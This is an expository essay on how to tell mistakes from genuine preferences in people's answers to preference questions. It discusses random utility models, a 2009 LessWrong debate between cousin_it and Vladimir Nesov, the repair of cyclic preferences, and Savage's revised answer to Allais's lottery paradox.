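# Telling Mistakes from Preferences in People's Answers to Preference Questions

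## What it means for an answer about one's own preferences to be wrong

A preference question asks a person which of two or more things she prefers, or how much she values something. Pollsters, economists, doctors and companies that train language models on people's ratings all ask such questions. A person who chooses the beach over the mountains on Monday may choose the mountains on Thursday. She may rank tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea, or take an answer back after thinking about it. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much of this variation reflects the person's preferences and how much is error. An answer can be an error only if there is something for it to be wrong about, and it is not obvious what that could be when the question is about preferences.

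The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone. A man who prefers instant coffee to espresso has not claimed that instant coffee is better. If he says that Lyon is larger than Paris, a census will show that he is wrong, but there is no similar record to check his taste in coffee against, and he seems to be the only authority on it.

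### Authority and its limits

Most philosophers grant people a special position with regard to their own minds. *Self-Knowledge* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides this into two claims: a person learns about her mental states by a method that nobody else can use to learn about them, and what she learns that way is more secure than most of what she knows about the outside world. Neither claim amounts to infallibility, and few philosophers, if any, now think people are infallible about all their mental states. In the encyclopedia's example, Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother, and Kate believes it. The therapist is mistaken, so Kate is too. An objection often credited to Wittgenstein goes further, holding that a person can be right only where she could also be wrong. If saying "I prefer A" were enough to make it true, the speaker would not be reporting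 anything.

Some philosophers attribute people's authority about their own minds to social convention. In their view, anyone who replies "no, you don't" to a sincere "I believe that it's raining" has misunderstood a rule of conversation, and that rule could hold even if people had no special insight into their own minds. An interviewer who follows the rule accepts an answer without learning whether it is true.

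Preferences may also be harder to know than beliefs. A person can find out whether she believes it will rain by looking at the sky rather than introspecting, but there is no such obvious place to look to find out what she wants. The philosopher Richard Moran explains people's authority over their beliefs and intentions by their capacity to deliberate. Webber (2016) objects that this explanation applies to desires only if the person already has some other way of knowing what she desires.

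People can recognize some wrong answers about preferences without a theory of self-knowledge. Suppose an airline asks a passenger whether she prefers a window or an aisle seat. She might misread the form, tick the wrong box, or forget how cold she was by the window last time. Or she might care only about legroom and choose the aisle because she wrongly believes it has more on that aircraft. In that case her answer reflects what she believes but not what she wants, and whether it counts as wrong depends on which of the two the question was about.

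The *given answer* is what a person says or chooses. The *correct answer* is the one that would state her preference truly, if there is one. *Noise* is variation in given answers that follows no pattern, and *bias* is a patterned departure of given answers from the correct answer. Repeating a question helps against noise, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but it does not reduce bias. If a form always lists the aisle seat first and a passenger leans towards whatever is listed first, asking her a hundred times produces a very precise estimate that is still too favorable to the aisle seat.

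People may not notice such a bias in themselves. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson presented in 1977, people said they preferred a product for its quality, although all the products were identical and the item's position seems to have driven the choice. The finding concerns only people's knowledge of *why* they prefer something, and Wilson later accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of responses they produce consciously.

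### Reading preferences off choices

One approach is to treat answers as choices rather than as reports of mental states. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, which economists call *revealed preference*. In its simplest form, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. The best-known requirement for consistent choices is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference: if she chooses X when Y is available, she should not elsewhere choose Y and turn down X. Taken strictly, this approach allows a person's answers to be inconsistent with each other, but they cannot misreport her preferences because her choices define those preferences.

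Most economists have not followed Samuelson that far. Critics point out that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, as the passenger's did. People also have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery, and the natural way to learn about those preferences is to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between treating the reply as another piece of behaviour, like reaching for a box on a shelf, and treating it as an introspective report. The reply can be false only if it is a report. Guala, a philosopher of economics, rejects the choice between defining preferences as behaviour and defining them as mental states, and takes them to be dispositions that depend on beliefs. On this view an answer can also be wrong, because a disposition can fail to show itself on a given occasion.

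A broken axiom doesn't prove a mistake either. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the fruit basket out of politeness. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her choices violate the Weak Axiom, but she wouldn't want to correct them. She minds taking the last piece of fruit, and the labels "apple" and "nothing" leave that out.

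### The random utility model

Answers that change from one occasion to the next call for a model with chance in it. The usual choice is the *random utility model*, in which each option has a fixed value for the person, its utility, and each answer reflects that value plus a random term. She says A when A's utility plus its random term is larger than B's utility plus its random term. In the most common version, the logistic one, it follows that

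P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

P(A over B) is the probability that she says A, uA and uB are the two utilities, and exp is the exponential function. The number b, which is zero or larger, measures how closely her answers follow the utilities. If b is zero, she is equally likely to name either option. As b grows, she names the option with the higher utility more often. With b at 1, she says A about 88% of the time if its utility is 2 higher than B's, and more than 99% of the time if it is 5 higher. Equivalently, the natural logarithm of the odds of A, ln(P/(1 − P)), equals b(uA − uB).

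This leaves open what the random term stands for. Daniel McFadden, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on such models, recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. His probabilities came from a distribution of tastes, with different people switching at different points as costs change, so they didn't involve mistakes. Economists need another explanation when they apply the model to one person who answers repeatedly. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes two common ones, which can share the same formula: either the preference itself fluctuates and every choice reveals it, or the preference is stable and the person makes random mistakes.

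### Seven answers out of ten

Suppose an interviewer asks a woman to choose between A and B ten times, with enough other questions in between that she does not just repeat her earlier answers from memory. She chooses A seven times and B three times.

A person who is repeatedly asked to choose between A and B may pick A 70% of the time for different reasons. She may have a utility for each option, with A's higher by about 0.85, the natural logarithm of 7/3, which gives a 70% chance of choosing A under the logistic formula when b is 1. She may instead always firmly prefer A but give the wrong answer 30% of the time because she mishears or presses the wrong key. She may want A 70% of the time because she likes a change, and let chance decide each answer in that proportion. Or she may have no settled preference and make up each answer from whatever comes to mind, which favours A seven times in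 ten.

All four accounts put the chance of A at 0.7 on each occasion. The probability of exactly seven As in ten is therefore the same under each of them, about 27%, and no statistical test on these answers can favour one account over another. More answers of the same kind would not help. Ten are few, to be sure: they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 93%, and a fair coin would come up with seven or more As about one time in six. Ten thousand answers would fix the rate at very nearly 70% and leave the four accounts exactly where they were. (They would come apart if the woman who likes a change kept count and made sure of three Bs in every ten, but then she would no longer be leaving each answer to chance.)

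Even under the random utility model, her answers determine only the product of b and the utility gap, which here is 0.85. The gap could be 0.85 with b at 1. It could also be 8.5 with b at 0.1, which would mean she cares a great deal but answers carelessly, or 0.085 with b at 10, which would mean she hardly cares but answers precisely. Researchers usually set b to 1 by convention, so they measure the gap in units of her own noise.

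Some proportions do make one explanation seem more likely than another. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) imagine a person who chooses x over y 99% of the time. She could be indifferent between the two and habitually break ties in favour of x, but they find it more plausible that she prefers x and that the rare y is due to "mistakes or changing moods". That seems right, but it rests on intuition, and the intuition does not settle whether she chose y by mistake or because her mood changed. There is also no obvious point between 99% and 70% at which the intuition stops applying.

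Answers to several different questions can at least rule out some explanations of a person's choices. In another example from Ok and Tserenjigmid, a person chooses x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always chooses y over z. Indifference cannot explain this, because if x were exactly as good to her as both y and z, then y and z would be equally good too. Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that it is more reasonable to think of her as undecided about x.

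### Four views of the variation

The accounts of the woman who said A seven times illustrate four general views of what her three Bs are.

When a person usually answers A but sometimes answers B, some people regard the Bs as errors. They hold that she preferred A all along and that the Bs misstate her preference. Others hold that she has no preference beyond the pattern in her answers, a leaning towards A of a certain strength that sometimes produces a B, so there is no further fact for the Bs to get wrong. The utility gap of 0.85 fits either view, depending on whether the random term is counted as part of her preference or as a disturbance that causes errors.

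Another group denies that the person had a settled preference to misstate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways in which a preference can be incomplete. Sometimes the person has a complete ranking that reflection or information would reveal, so a correct answer exists but she has not found it yet. Sometimes she could settle the matter in more than one way, and nothing about her determines which. Sometimes she cannot settle it at all, as when someone has to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) lists reasons for hesitating, including that the options are too close to tell apart, that both are poor or both very attractive, and that each has good and bad attributes. Observers find it hard to distinguish these states from each other and from indifference, a problem that Gerasimou's *Eliciting and Distinguishing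 Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) addresses.

On the remaining view, she wants some of the variation in her answers. Her B answers are then neither mistakes nor signs of doubt, and a record that left them out would misdescribe her preferences.

### Choosing on someone's behalf

The four views can all give the same forecast of the woman's next answer to the same question, a 70% chance of A. But they lead to different conclusions when somebody has to act on her answers for her. Agranov and Ortoleva remark that judgments about people's welfare vary greatly with the interpretation, and so do predictions about situations unlike those in which the researcher collected the answers.

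Suppose A and B are hospital dinners, the woman is a patient, and a nurse can either order ten dinners in advance or ask her every evening. If the Bs were slips, the nurse should order A ten times. Asking every evening would be worse, because the patient would get B whenever she slipped. If each answer is her preference at that moment, the nurse should ask. If the nurse can't ask, ten As are still the best guess. They would match what the patient would have said on about seven evenings, compared with about six for a random mixture in her own proportions, but on the other three she would get a dinner she didn't want. If she wants variety, the nurse should order seven As and three Bs rather than ten As. If she has no settled preference, her answers don't determine what the nurse should order, and the nurse could go by cost or nutrition, or help her make up her mind.

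Here too, the split in the patient's answers depends only on the product of b and the utility gap. Suppose she also answers seven to three when the nurse asks which of two wards she would rather be in, and the nurse can arrange either the dinner or the ward but not both. If the ward question was long and confusing, b may have been 0.1 and the gap 8.5. If the dinner question was clear and she answered it with care, b may have been 10 and the gap 0.085. The ward would then matter to her a hundred times as much as the dinner, even though the two sets of answers would look the same.

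## The 2009 exchange: should noise count as part of a preference?

In 2009 two commenters on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued about whether the inconsistencies in a person's answers are part of her preferences. The argument began under a post called "The Utility Curve of the Human Population", after another reader called expected utility, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, the right thing to optimize "almost by definition". One commenter, cousin_it, replied that this wasn't clear, because real people's preferences may not fit a utility function at all. The other, Vladimir Nesov, thought cousin_it was confusing what people prefer with what they say.

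### Repairing a cycle

cousin_it described a person's preferences as a graph. Each point is a hypothetical situation, and an arrow between two points shows which one she prefers. He thought that the graph of any actual human is incomplete, so that some pairs have no arrow, and that it can contain cycles, in which following the arrows leads back to the start. A utility function gives every situation a number, so it can't reproduce either feature. Any two numbers can be compared, and numbers don't go round in circles. Turning the graph into a utility function therefore means changing it somewhere, and cousin_it saw no obvious canonical way to do it.

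The gaps are less of a problem than the cycles, because filling a gap only adds an answer, while removing a cycle contradicts one the person gave. The gaps may not need filling at all. *How Not to be Stupid*, another LessWrong post, at first argued that a sensible agent cannot have options it can't compare, but its author withdrew the argument on 29 April 2009.

Suppose a woman has found three flats. She says she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dropping any one of these answers breaks the cycle, and the other two then fix the whole ranking:

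| Answer dropped | Ranking that remains, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Each ranking keeps two of her answers and reverses the third. Across the rankings, each flat comes first once and last once, so an estate agent can't tell from her three answers which flat to hold for her.

The agent might suspect that one answer was a slip, but she could have reached all three by the same rule. Say that A is the cheapest flat and C the dearest, B is the largest and A the smallest, and C is the nearest to her work and B the farthest away. If she always picks the flat that wins on two of the three counts, she will pick A over B for price and distance, B over C for price and size, and C over A for size and distance. None of these answers stands out as the wrong one. (Had the agent asked her to rank all three flats at once, she would have had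 to produce some order, and the cycle would not have come to light.)

Knowing how strongly she prefers each flat helps, but it doesn't settle her ranking. Suppose she would pay £6 a week to have A rather than B, £2 to have B rather than C, and £1 to have C rather than A. One obvious repair is to drop the weakest answer, C over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. Another is to find the utilities that best fit all three amounts by least squares. The three differences in utility, from A to B to C and back to A, must add up to zero. Hers add up to 9, so this method subtracts 3 from each. That puts A 3 above B, B 1 below C, and C 2 below A. The ranking is then A, C, B, which reverses two of her three answers. Both repairs are reasonable, but they disagree about B and C, even though she answered that question directly.

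The method of closest fit is a simple case of Hodge decomposition. It splits the strengths of her preferences into a part that utilities can explain and a part that only runs around the cycle, and this split is unique. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* recommends this efficient method for preferences between lotteries, but also finds that graphs with a strength on each arrow cannot represent some common inconsistencies in what people report. For preferences without lotteries, it compares three repair algorithms on computing time and five other criteria, and finds that two of them are functionally equivalent. Choosing between the algorithms still requires someone to decide how much each criterion matters.

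The agent could also declare the three flats equally good. If nobody knows the strengths, this is the only ranking that treats the flats alike, so it is arguably the canonical repair that cousin_it could not find. But it contradicts all three of her answers, since each time she said that one flat was better.

So cousin_it seems to have been right about cycles, with a qualification. A repair can be unique once somebody has chosen a rule for making it, but the woman's answers do not determine which rule to use, and the rule does not establish that she made a mistake. *turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* explicitly sets aside the separate problem of telling which actions come from inconsistent preferences and which from merely unusual ones. One can also leave the graph unrepaired. Heitzig (2002), in *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, argues that people's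 actual preferences are generally incomplete, and that a satisfactory rule for choosing has to accept them as they are.

### Nesov's reply

Nesov denied that the graph of the woman's answers was the graph of her preferences, but he offered no repair of his own. He said that by preference he did not mean choice, which is prone to whim, and cousin_it answered, "Whims are all we can observe."

They agreed that a large enough utility function could reproduce anything a person does, including mistakes. Nesov called this both trivial and useless, since a copy of a person is no improvement on the person, and cousin_it said he wanted to represent preferences rather than mimic behaviour. Kaj_Sotala (2010) made a similar concession on the same site the following February, writing in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* that such a function could exist in principle, but that there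 are infinitely many ways to model one person's preferences. The dispute was about what would make one of those models the right one. Nesov thought something does, and he based this on four claims of unequal strength.

Nesov was surely right that "the correct answer" and "the answer given" mean different things. When an airline passenger ticks the wrong box, the answer given differs from the correct one. But a difference in meaning does not guarantee that a correct answer exists in every case. For example, "the largest prime number" means something different from "the largest prime number anyone has found", but there is no largest prime number. Nesov did not claim to have defined the correct answer. He thought defining given answers was easy for anyone who starts from physics, and defining correct ones was a large part of the work of building an AI with good goals.

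He also said that the presence of noise in someone's answers does not make the noise part of the signal. The logic is hard to fault, since a crackling radio gives no reason to think that the orchestra crackled. But a radio engineer can compare the loudspeaker's output with the studio recording, and she already knows that listeners want the recording. Morgan (2020), in *Putting noise in its place*, defines noise as "information out of place", so what counts as noise depends on what someone is looking for. Wrong ticks on the airline's form are noise to the manager who assigns the seats, but the form's designer wants to know about them. Montuschi, in *There Is “Noise,” and Noise*, argues that people should not always remove what they classify as noise, because it can be useful. We can't tell from Nesov's point alone whether the hospital patient's three Bs in ten are noise, since she may like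 variety.

Nesov's appeal to the person's own judgment is more persuasive. "There is even a strong human intuition that there are errors", he wrote, adding that if he saw he had made one, he would not want anyone to count it as correct by definition. Leonard Savage had said much the same in the 1950s about one of his own choices between lotteries. A *recognised mistake* is an answer that the person reconsiders and says was wrong. Her judgment is evidence that the list of answers doesn't contain, and anyone who holds that answers are all there is has to explain why it should count for less than the answer she rejects.

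One explanation is that the verdict is just one more answer. Suppose a woman says A 70% of the time, and when she reconsiders she draws again with the same odds. She will switch from A to B in 21% of cases and from B to A in another 21%, and each time she may sincerely say that she has corrected herself. Second thoughts deserve more weight than another draw only if they differ from first thoughts in some way. If she said A 90% of the time on reflection, whatever she had said before, she would switch from B to A in 27% of cases and from A to B in only 7%. That imbalance would show that reflection favours A but not why, since a patient who gives in to a persuasive nurse could produce the same numbers.

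The woman with three flats may also be unable to identify the mistake herself. She might agree that her answers are inconsistent but have no idea which one to withdraw.

Nesov's last claim was that the questions that matter are too large to put to a human. He saw a preference as a comparison between whole courses the world might take, while an interviewer asks yes-or-no questions in English. Such a question leaves out relevant details before the person can make an error. For example, "Beach or mountains?" omits the weather, the cost and the company, so someone who answers "beach" on Monday and "mountains" on Thursday may have answered two different questions correctly.

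Twenty yes-or-no features can describe 1,048,576 situations, which make about 550 billion pairs. A person answering one question a second, without sleep, would need more than 17,000 years to compare them all. If an interviewer sorted the situations as she answered, and never asked about A and C once she had put A over B and B over C, she would need only about 20 million questions and could finish in under eight months. But this shortcut assumes that her preferences are transitive, meaning that she also prefers A to C, and a cycle violates that assumption.

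cousin_it doubted that larger questions would help. People would still reverse themselves, he wrote, "or just melt down". There is also a tension between this claim and the appeal to recognised mistakes, which Nesov does not seem to have noticed. He said that the correct answers he cared about belong to questions that nobody could physically put to a human, and that no human could answer. In that case nobody can take back an answer to one of them either, and the person's own recognition of her errors, his best evidence that correct answers exist, is not available for the questions he thought most important. He would have to define the correct answer in some other way, perhaps as what she would say under ideal conditions.

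### Is there a Platonic market price?

Near the end of the exchange, cousin_it told Nesov that he needed "at least a conceptual way to tell signal from noise". He was asking what would make an answer about preferences wrong, even if no practical test could ever detect the error. He then asked whether Nesov also believed in an "ideal Platonic market price" that real-world noise taints. Nesov replied that he didn't understand market prices well enough to use the analogy, and repeated that treating noise as part of the signal ignores the fact that it is noise.

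cousin_it evidently expected the idea of a Platonic price to sound absurd. Financial economists, however, had been working with something close to it for years. Fischer Black (1986), in *Noise*, distinguishes the price of a share from its value. Some people trade on noise as if it were information, which pushes the price away from the value, and better-informed traders tend to push it back. Black accepted that nobody can observe the value. He suggested calling a market efficient if the price lies between half the value and twice the value, admitted that the factor of two was arbitrary, and thought that almost all markets meet this standard almost all of the time.

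Richard Roll (1984) had shown how to measure one kind of noise from prices alone, in *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread in an Efficient Market*. Dealers buy shares for slightly less than they sell them for, so the recorded price bounces up and down between the two even when the value has not moved. In a simple version of his model,

p(t) = m(t) + c·q(t)

where p(t) is the price of trade number t, m(t) is the underlying value, c is half the gap between the dealer's two prices, and q(t) is +1 if the customer buys and −1 if she sells. Customers buy or sell at random, like tosses of a fair coin, whatever the value is doing. A price that has just bounced up is then more likely to fall next time, and the covariance between one price change and the next, a measure of how far they move together, is −c². If a researcher measures prices in dollars and finds a covariance of −0.0025,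 then c is 5 cents and the dealer's gap is 10 cents.

The calculation works because Roll assumes that past changes in the value don't predict future ones, so any tendency of prices to reverse must come from the bounce. If the value itself tended to reverse, the formula would include those reversals in the noise too, and if the covariance were positive, the formula would give no answer. The assumption is fairly plausible in an active market, because if traders could see from past prices that the value was about to rise, they would buy at once and the price would rise straight away.

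This greatly weakens cousin_it's rhetorical question. Economists can reasonably posit a quantity they never observe and estimate how far noise moves the price around it, so there could be a preference behind our whims even though whims are all we can observe. But cousin_it's demand for a criterion is still reasonable, because Roll can separate the two parts of a price only by specifying beforehand how each behaves, and Nesov had said nothing comparable about preferences and errors.

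Roll's assumption does not carry over to preferences either. A researcher who borrowed it would treat lasting changes in a person's answers as changes in her preference, and changes that soon reverse as noise. If the hospital patient asked for chicken on most evenings and fish on Tuesday, the researcher would treat the fish as an error. But the patient may really have wanted fish that day. Tastes can change briefly, and traders do not compete away the predictable changes in them as they do with prices.

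A share's value also means something apart from its price, because the share entitles its owner to future dividends. An investor who holds it long enough can compare what she paid with what she received, although she still has to decide how much to discount later dividends. It is harder to find a similar check for a preference. The patient's enjoyment of her dinner may not show which dinner she prefers, because she may prefer the one she enjoys less if it is better for her heart.

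## Savage's corrected answer to Allais's lottery problem

Nesov's best evidence that correct answers exist was that people sometimes recognise their own mistakes. A famous example is the American statistician Leonard Savage, who went to a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952 to present his axioms for consistent choice. Over lunch the French economist Maurice Allais asked him two questions about lotteries, and Savage's answers violated his own axioms. He later changed one answer and explained why in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

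### The four gambles

*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reproduces the two questions with the sums Savage used in his book. In 2020 money, the prizes would be about ten times as large. One question is a choice between Gamble 1 and Gamble 2, and the other is a choice between Gamble 3 and Gamble 4.

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
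|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, and he expected many of his readers to do the same. Gamble 1 makes a person rich for certain, and the chance of becoming much richer may not make up for even a small risk of getting nothing. Gambles 3 and 4 offer nearly equal chances of winning, so the larger prize looks better. *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018) reports that in experiments published between 1968 and 1979, 27% to 61% of subjects gave inconsistent answers to problems like this one, and that most of those subjects chose as Savage had.

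Nobody who maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted utility of the prizes, can choose Gambles 1 and 4. The zero point of the utility scale is arbitrary, so let the utility of nothing be 0, and let s be the utility of $500,000 and t the utility of $2,500,000. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

s > 0.10t + 0.89s, and therefore 0.11s > 0.10t.

If she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

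0.10t > 0.11s.

These contradict each other whatever s and t are. Supposing that she is very cautious doesn't remove the contradiction, because anyone who takes the certain $500,000 must think $2,500,000 is less than 10% better than $500,000, and a person who thinks that will also take Gamble 3.

The relevant axiom is *independence*. Suppose a person prefers one lottery to another. She should still prefer it if she has only some chance of playing the lottery she picks, as long as what she gets otherwise doesn't depend on her pick. In both of Allais's pairs of gambles, she has an 11% chance of playing the lottery she picks, which is either a certain $500,000 or a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise nothing. In the other 89% of cases, Gambles 1 and 2 both pay $500,000, and Gambles 3 and 4 both pay nothing. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 to prefer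 Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

### A hundred tickets

Savage wrote that people who have tentatively accepted a theory of how to choose must study the cases in which it seems to lead them astray, and decide by reflection whether to keep their first impression or side with the theory. He did this with his own theory by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
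|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If a ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, Savage's choice of gamble makes no difference in either question. He therefore looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 3 is the same as Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 is the same as Gamble 2. That left one decision, whether to give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the gift, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He said that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his original answers.

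The table shows that his two answers conflicted, but not which one was wrong. He would have been just as consistent if he had kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. The woman with three flats had the same problem. Savage decided which answer was wrong by asking himself a further question, about the gift, and trusting his response. But that response was also a preference, and he gave no reason to think it more reliable than his answers at lunch.

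Savage knew that "error" was an odd word to use. In one important sense, he wrote, preferences "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error". A man can't be wrong to prefer instant coffee, for example. But in a "more subtle sense they can be", which Savage explained only by an example. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he certainly wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realises that he has made an error, though he has learned nothing new about cars or radios. A preference seems to be wrong in this sense if the person rejects it after looking at the same options in a way he considers better.

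Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage never explains why the second way of looking at the choice is better. $93.85 seems small next to the price of a car but large by itself, much as one percentage point seems small between 89% and 90% but large between 0 and 1%. Savage assumed that the man was too careless about $93.85 in the showroom. But when people turn down small bets that favour them, economists often explain this by saying that people are too sensitive to small sums. If they are right, the man may have seen the $93.85 in proportion only when he was also spending two thousand dollars.

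Ordinary mistakes are easier to locate. A woman who adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853 has broken her own rules of arithmetic, and she will find the slip in the tens column if she checks her work. Dietrich and colleagues find no similar slip in Savage's lunchtime answers. He had all the sums and probabilities in front of him, and nothing suggests that he misread them or acted against his better judgement. Even if he overlooked the parallel between the two questions, noticing it would only have given him a second preference between Gambles 3 and 4, opposed to the one he already had.

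### Gilboa's test

In *Models in Decision Theory and Economics*, the decision theorist Gilboa describes rationality as "robustness", meaning that a decision is rational for a person if she still likes it after someone shows her an analysis of it. The analysis must not include new facts. A woman who regrets buying a lottery ticket after the draw has learned which number won, so her regret does not make the purchase irrational.

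By this definition, whether an answer is a mistake depends on the person who gave it. Savage saw the analysis and wanted to change his choice of Gamble 4, so for him it was a mistake. Allais also knew the analysis, but according to Mongin he presented himself as someone who had reflected fully and would not change his mind even when facing an opponent, so the same answers were not a mistake for him. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) use a similar definition in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, and they are among several groups of experimenters who have tested whether other people do as Savage did. Whether an axiom is a good standard then depends partly on how people react to it. Shafer (1986) had already argued in *Savage Revisited* that Savage could not separate his case for his axioms from evidence about how people choose.

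Gilboa's test also uses the person's revision to identify which answer she rejects, while independence implies only that the two answers conflict. But what she wants to change may depend on the analysis she sees. Suppose a woman starts with Gambles 1 and 4, switches from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 when she sees the ticket table, and returns to Gamble 4 when Allais gives her his reasons. She has now wanted to change both her choice of Gamble 4 and her choice of Gamble 3, so by this test both choices were irrational.

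Some writers want a standard that doesn't need her agreement. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website of writings about rationality, argues that anyone who gives the common answers can become a "money pump", a person who pays again and again for nothing. With Savage's sums, this could happen if a dealer is about to roll a hundred-sided die and will pay the woman $500,000 if it shows 11 or less. This is Gamble 3. She prefers Gamble 4, in which a roll of 11 or less gives her ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, so she pays a cent to switch. The die shows 7. She now prefers a certain $500,000 to the remaining risk, so she pays another cent to switch back and has spent two cents to end up with the gamble she started with.

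The argument is weaker than it looks, because she can refuse the first exchange if she foresees the second. Dietrich and colleagues cite 2001 work by Cubitt and Sugden showing that money-pump arguments are not valid in general. Allais gave a different reply at the conference, when Paul Samuelson defended independence by imagining that part of the uncertainty had already been resolved. Allais thought that a person could reasonably judge the remaining gamble one way while there was still a large risk of getting nothing, and another way once the die had shown 7 and that risk was gone.

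### Allais's reasons

Allais meant his problem as a challenge to expected utility as a standard of rationality, not as evidence that people are irrational. Mongin reads the conference proceedings as showing that almost everyone there already accepted that expected utility describes real people badly. They disagreed about whether a "rational man" should follow it. Allais thought that a very prudent person could reasonably choose Gambles 1 and 4, because Gamble 1 guarantees her a considerable sum. Gambles 3 and 4 guarantee her nothing, so she can reasonably be bolder when choosing between them.

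He also thought that people should not value the chances in a lottery one at a time. Eleven tickets that pay $500,000 may mean something different to a woman depending on whether her other 89 tickets also pay $500,000 or pay nothing. With Gamble 2 she is almost sure to be rich, so drawing ticket 1 would be a disaster, whereas with Gamble 4 she expects to get nothing anyway. If that difference matters to her, Savage was wrong to set aside tickets 12 to 100 in his first step. His lunchtime answers may then have been correct, including the one he later argued himself out of.

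Mongin doesn't think these reasons alone make the common answers rational, since a concern for certainty is neither rational nor irrational in itself. He gives the reasons more weight when a person has adopted a general rule, such as taking a sure gain whenever it is large enough, and is prepared to defend it.

There is also a difficulty with the table. Allais had specified only probabilities, so Savage had to decide which tickets win. Hagen pointed out in 1972 that other arrangements fit the same probabilities. For example, Gamble 4 could win on the last ten tickets:

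| | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $0 | $2,500,000 |

If Savage had crossed out the tickets on which these two gambles pay the same, he would have had 21 left rather than 11, and the choice would no longer have looked like the one between Gambles 1 and 2.

Mongin calls Savage's reasoning specious for this reason, which seems too harsh. If a person cares only about the probability of each prize, both versions of Gamble 4 are equally good to her, and Savage can use whichever makes the comparison easier. But he then relies on that assumption, and on transitivity, to carry her preference from one version to the other. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests refocusing the dispute on these two principles. Some people may have reason to reject the assumption about probabilities.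 A woman who would hate to learn that her ticket had won under the gamble she turned down will care which tickets win. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) accept in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that a person might rationally break an axiom to avoid such regret.

### Telling correction from persuasion

Savage's report would be the same whether the table had revealed what he preferred all along or had changed his preference. Dietrich and colleagues imagine someone with no knowledge of decision theory who follows all of Savage's steps and finds them convincing. She now prefers Gamble 3 when she looks at the tickets and Gamble 4 when she looks at the percentages. Savage wrote that whenever he placed his own conflicting preferences side by side, he found that he no longer held at least one of them. But she might not lose her preference for Gamble 4, and even if she did,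 it might return when she looked at the percentages again.

One could therefore ask her the question again some weeks later, in its original wording, without the table. Someone who has found a mistake in her addition does not return to the wrong total when she sees the numbers again. If the woman goes back to Gamble 4, the table probably changed her answer only while she was looking at it. If she stays with Gamble 3, that is weaker evidence that she corrected a mistake, because the effects of persuasion can last too.

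Giving people both sides of the argument would be more informative. Half could see Savage's table and then hear Allais's reasons, and the other half could do the reverse. If most people end up agreeing with the side they saw or heard last, they are being persuaded. Some should see Hagen's arrangement of the tickets instead of Savage's, since a correction should not depend on which tickets happen to win.

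Mongin warns that people may take an experimenter's explanation as an argument for one of the answers. He proposes that they first choose between gambles, then rate general rules of conduct, and finally choose between new gambles. Someone who applies a rule they endorsed to the new gambles has at least done some thinking of their own, although their answer could still be mistaken.

Savage would do fairly well on some of these tests. He had heard Allais's case, and two years later he stood by Gamble 3 in print while admitting that Gamble 4 still attracted him. But he had also built a theory in which such tables are the basic way to describe a choice, so he was more likely than most people to trust what he saw in a table.

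## Experiments that let people take back their answers

Savage took back his answer on his own, and he had a theory to defend. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave other people choices in which people tend to violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. But somebody who changes an answer while talking to an expert may only be deferring to the expert. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments both for and against their choices in Allais's problem and a similar one, and few changed their answers. However, only 29 people took part, and the prizes were imaginary.

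According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), the prevailing view among economists after these studies was that people who break the axioms usually do so on purpose. Nielsen and Rehbeck reopened the question in 2022, using real money and asking people beforehand which axioms they wanted to follow.

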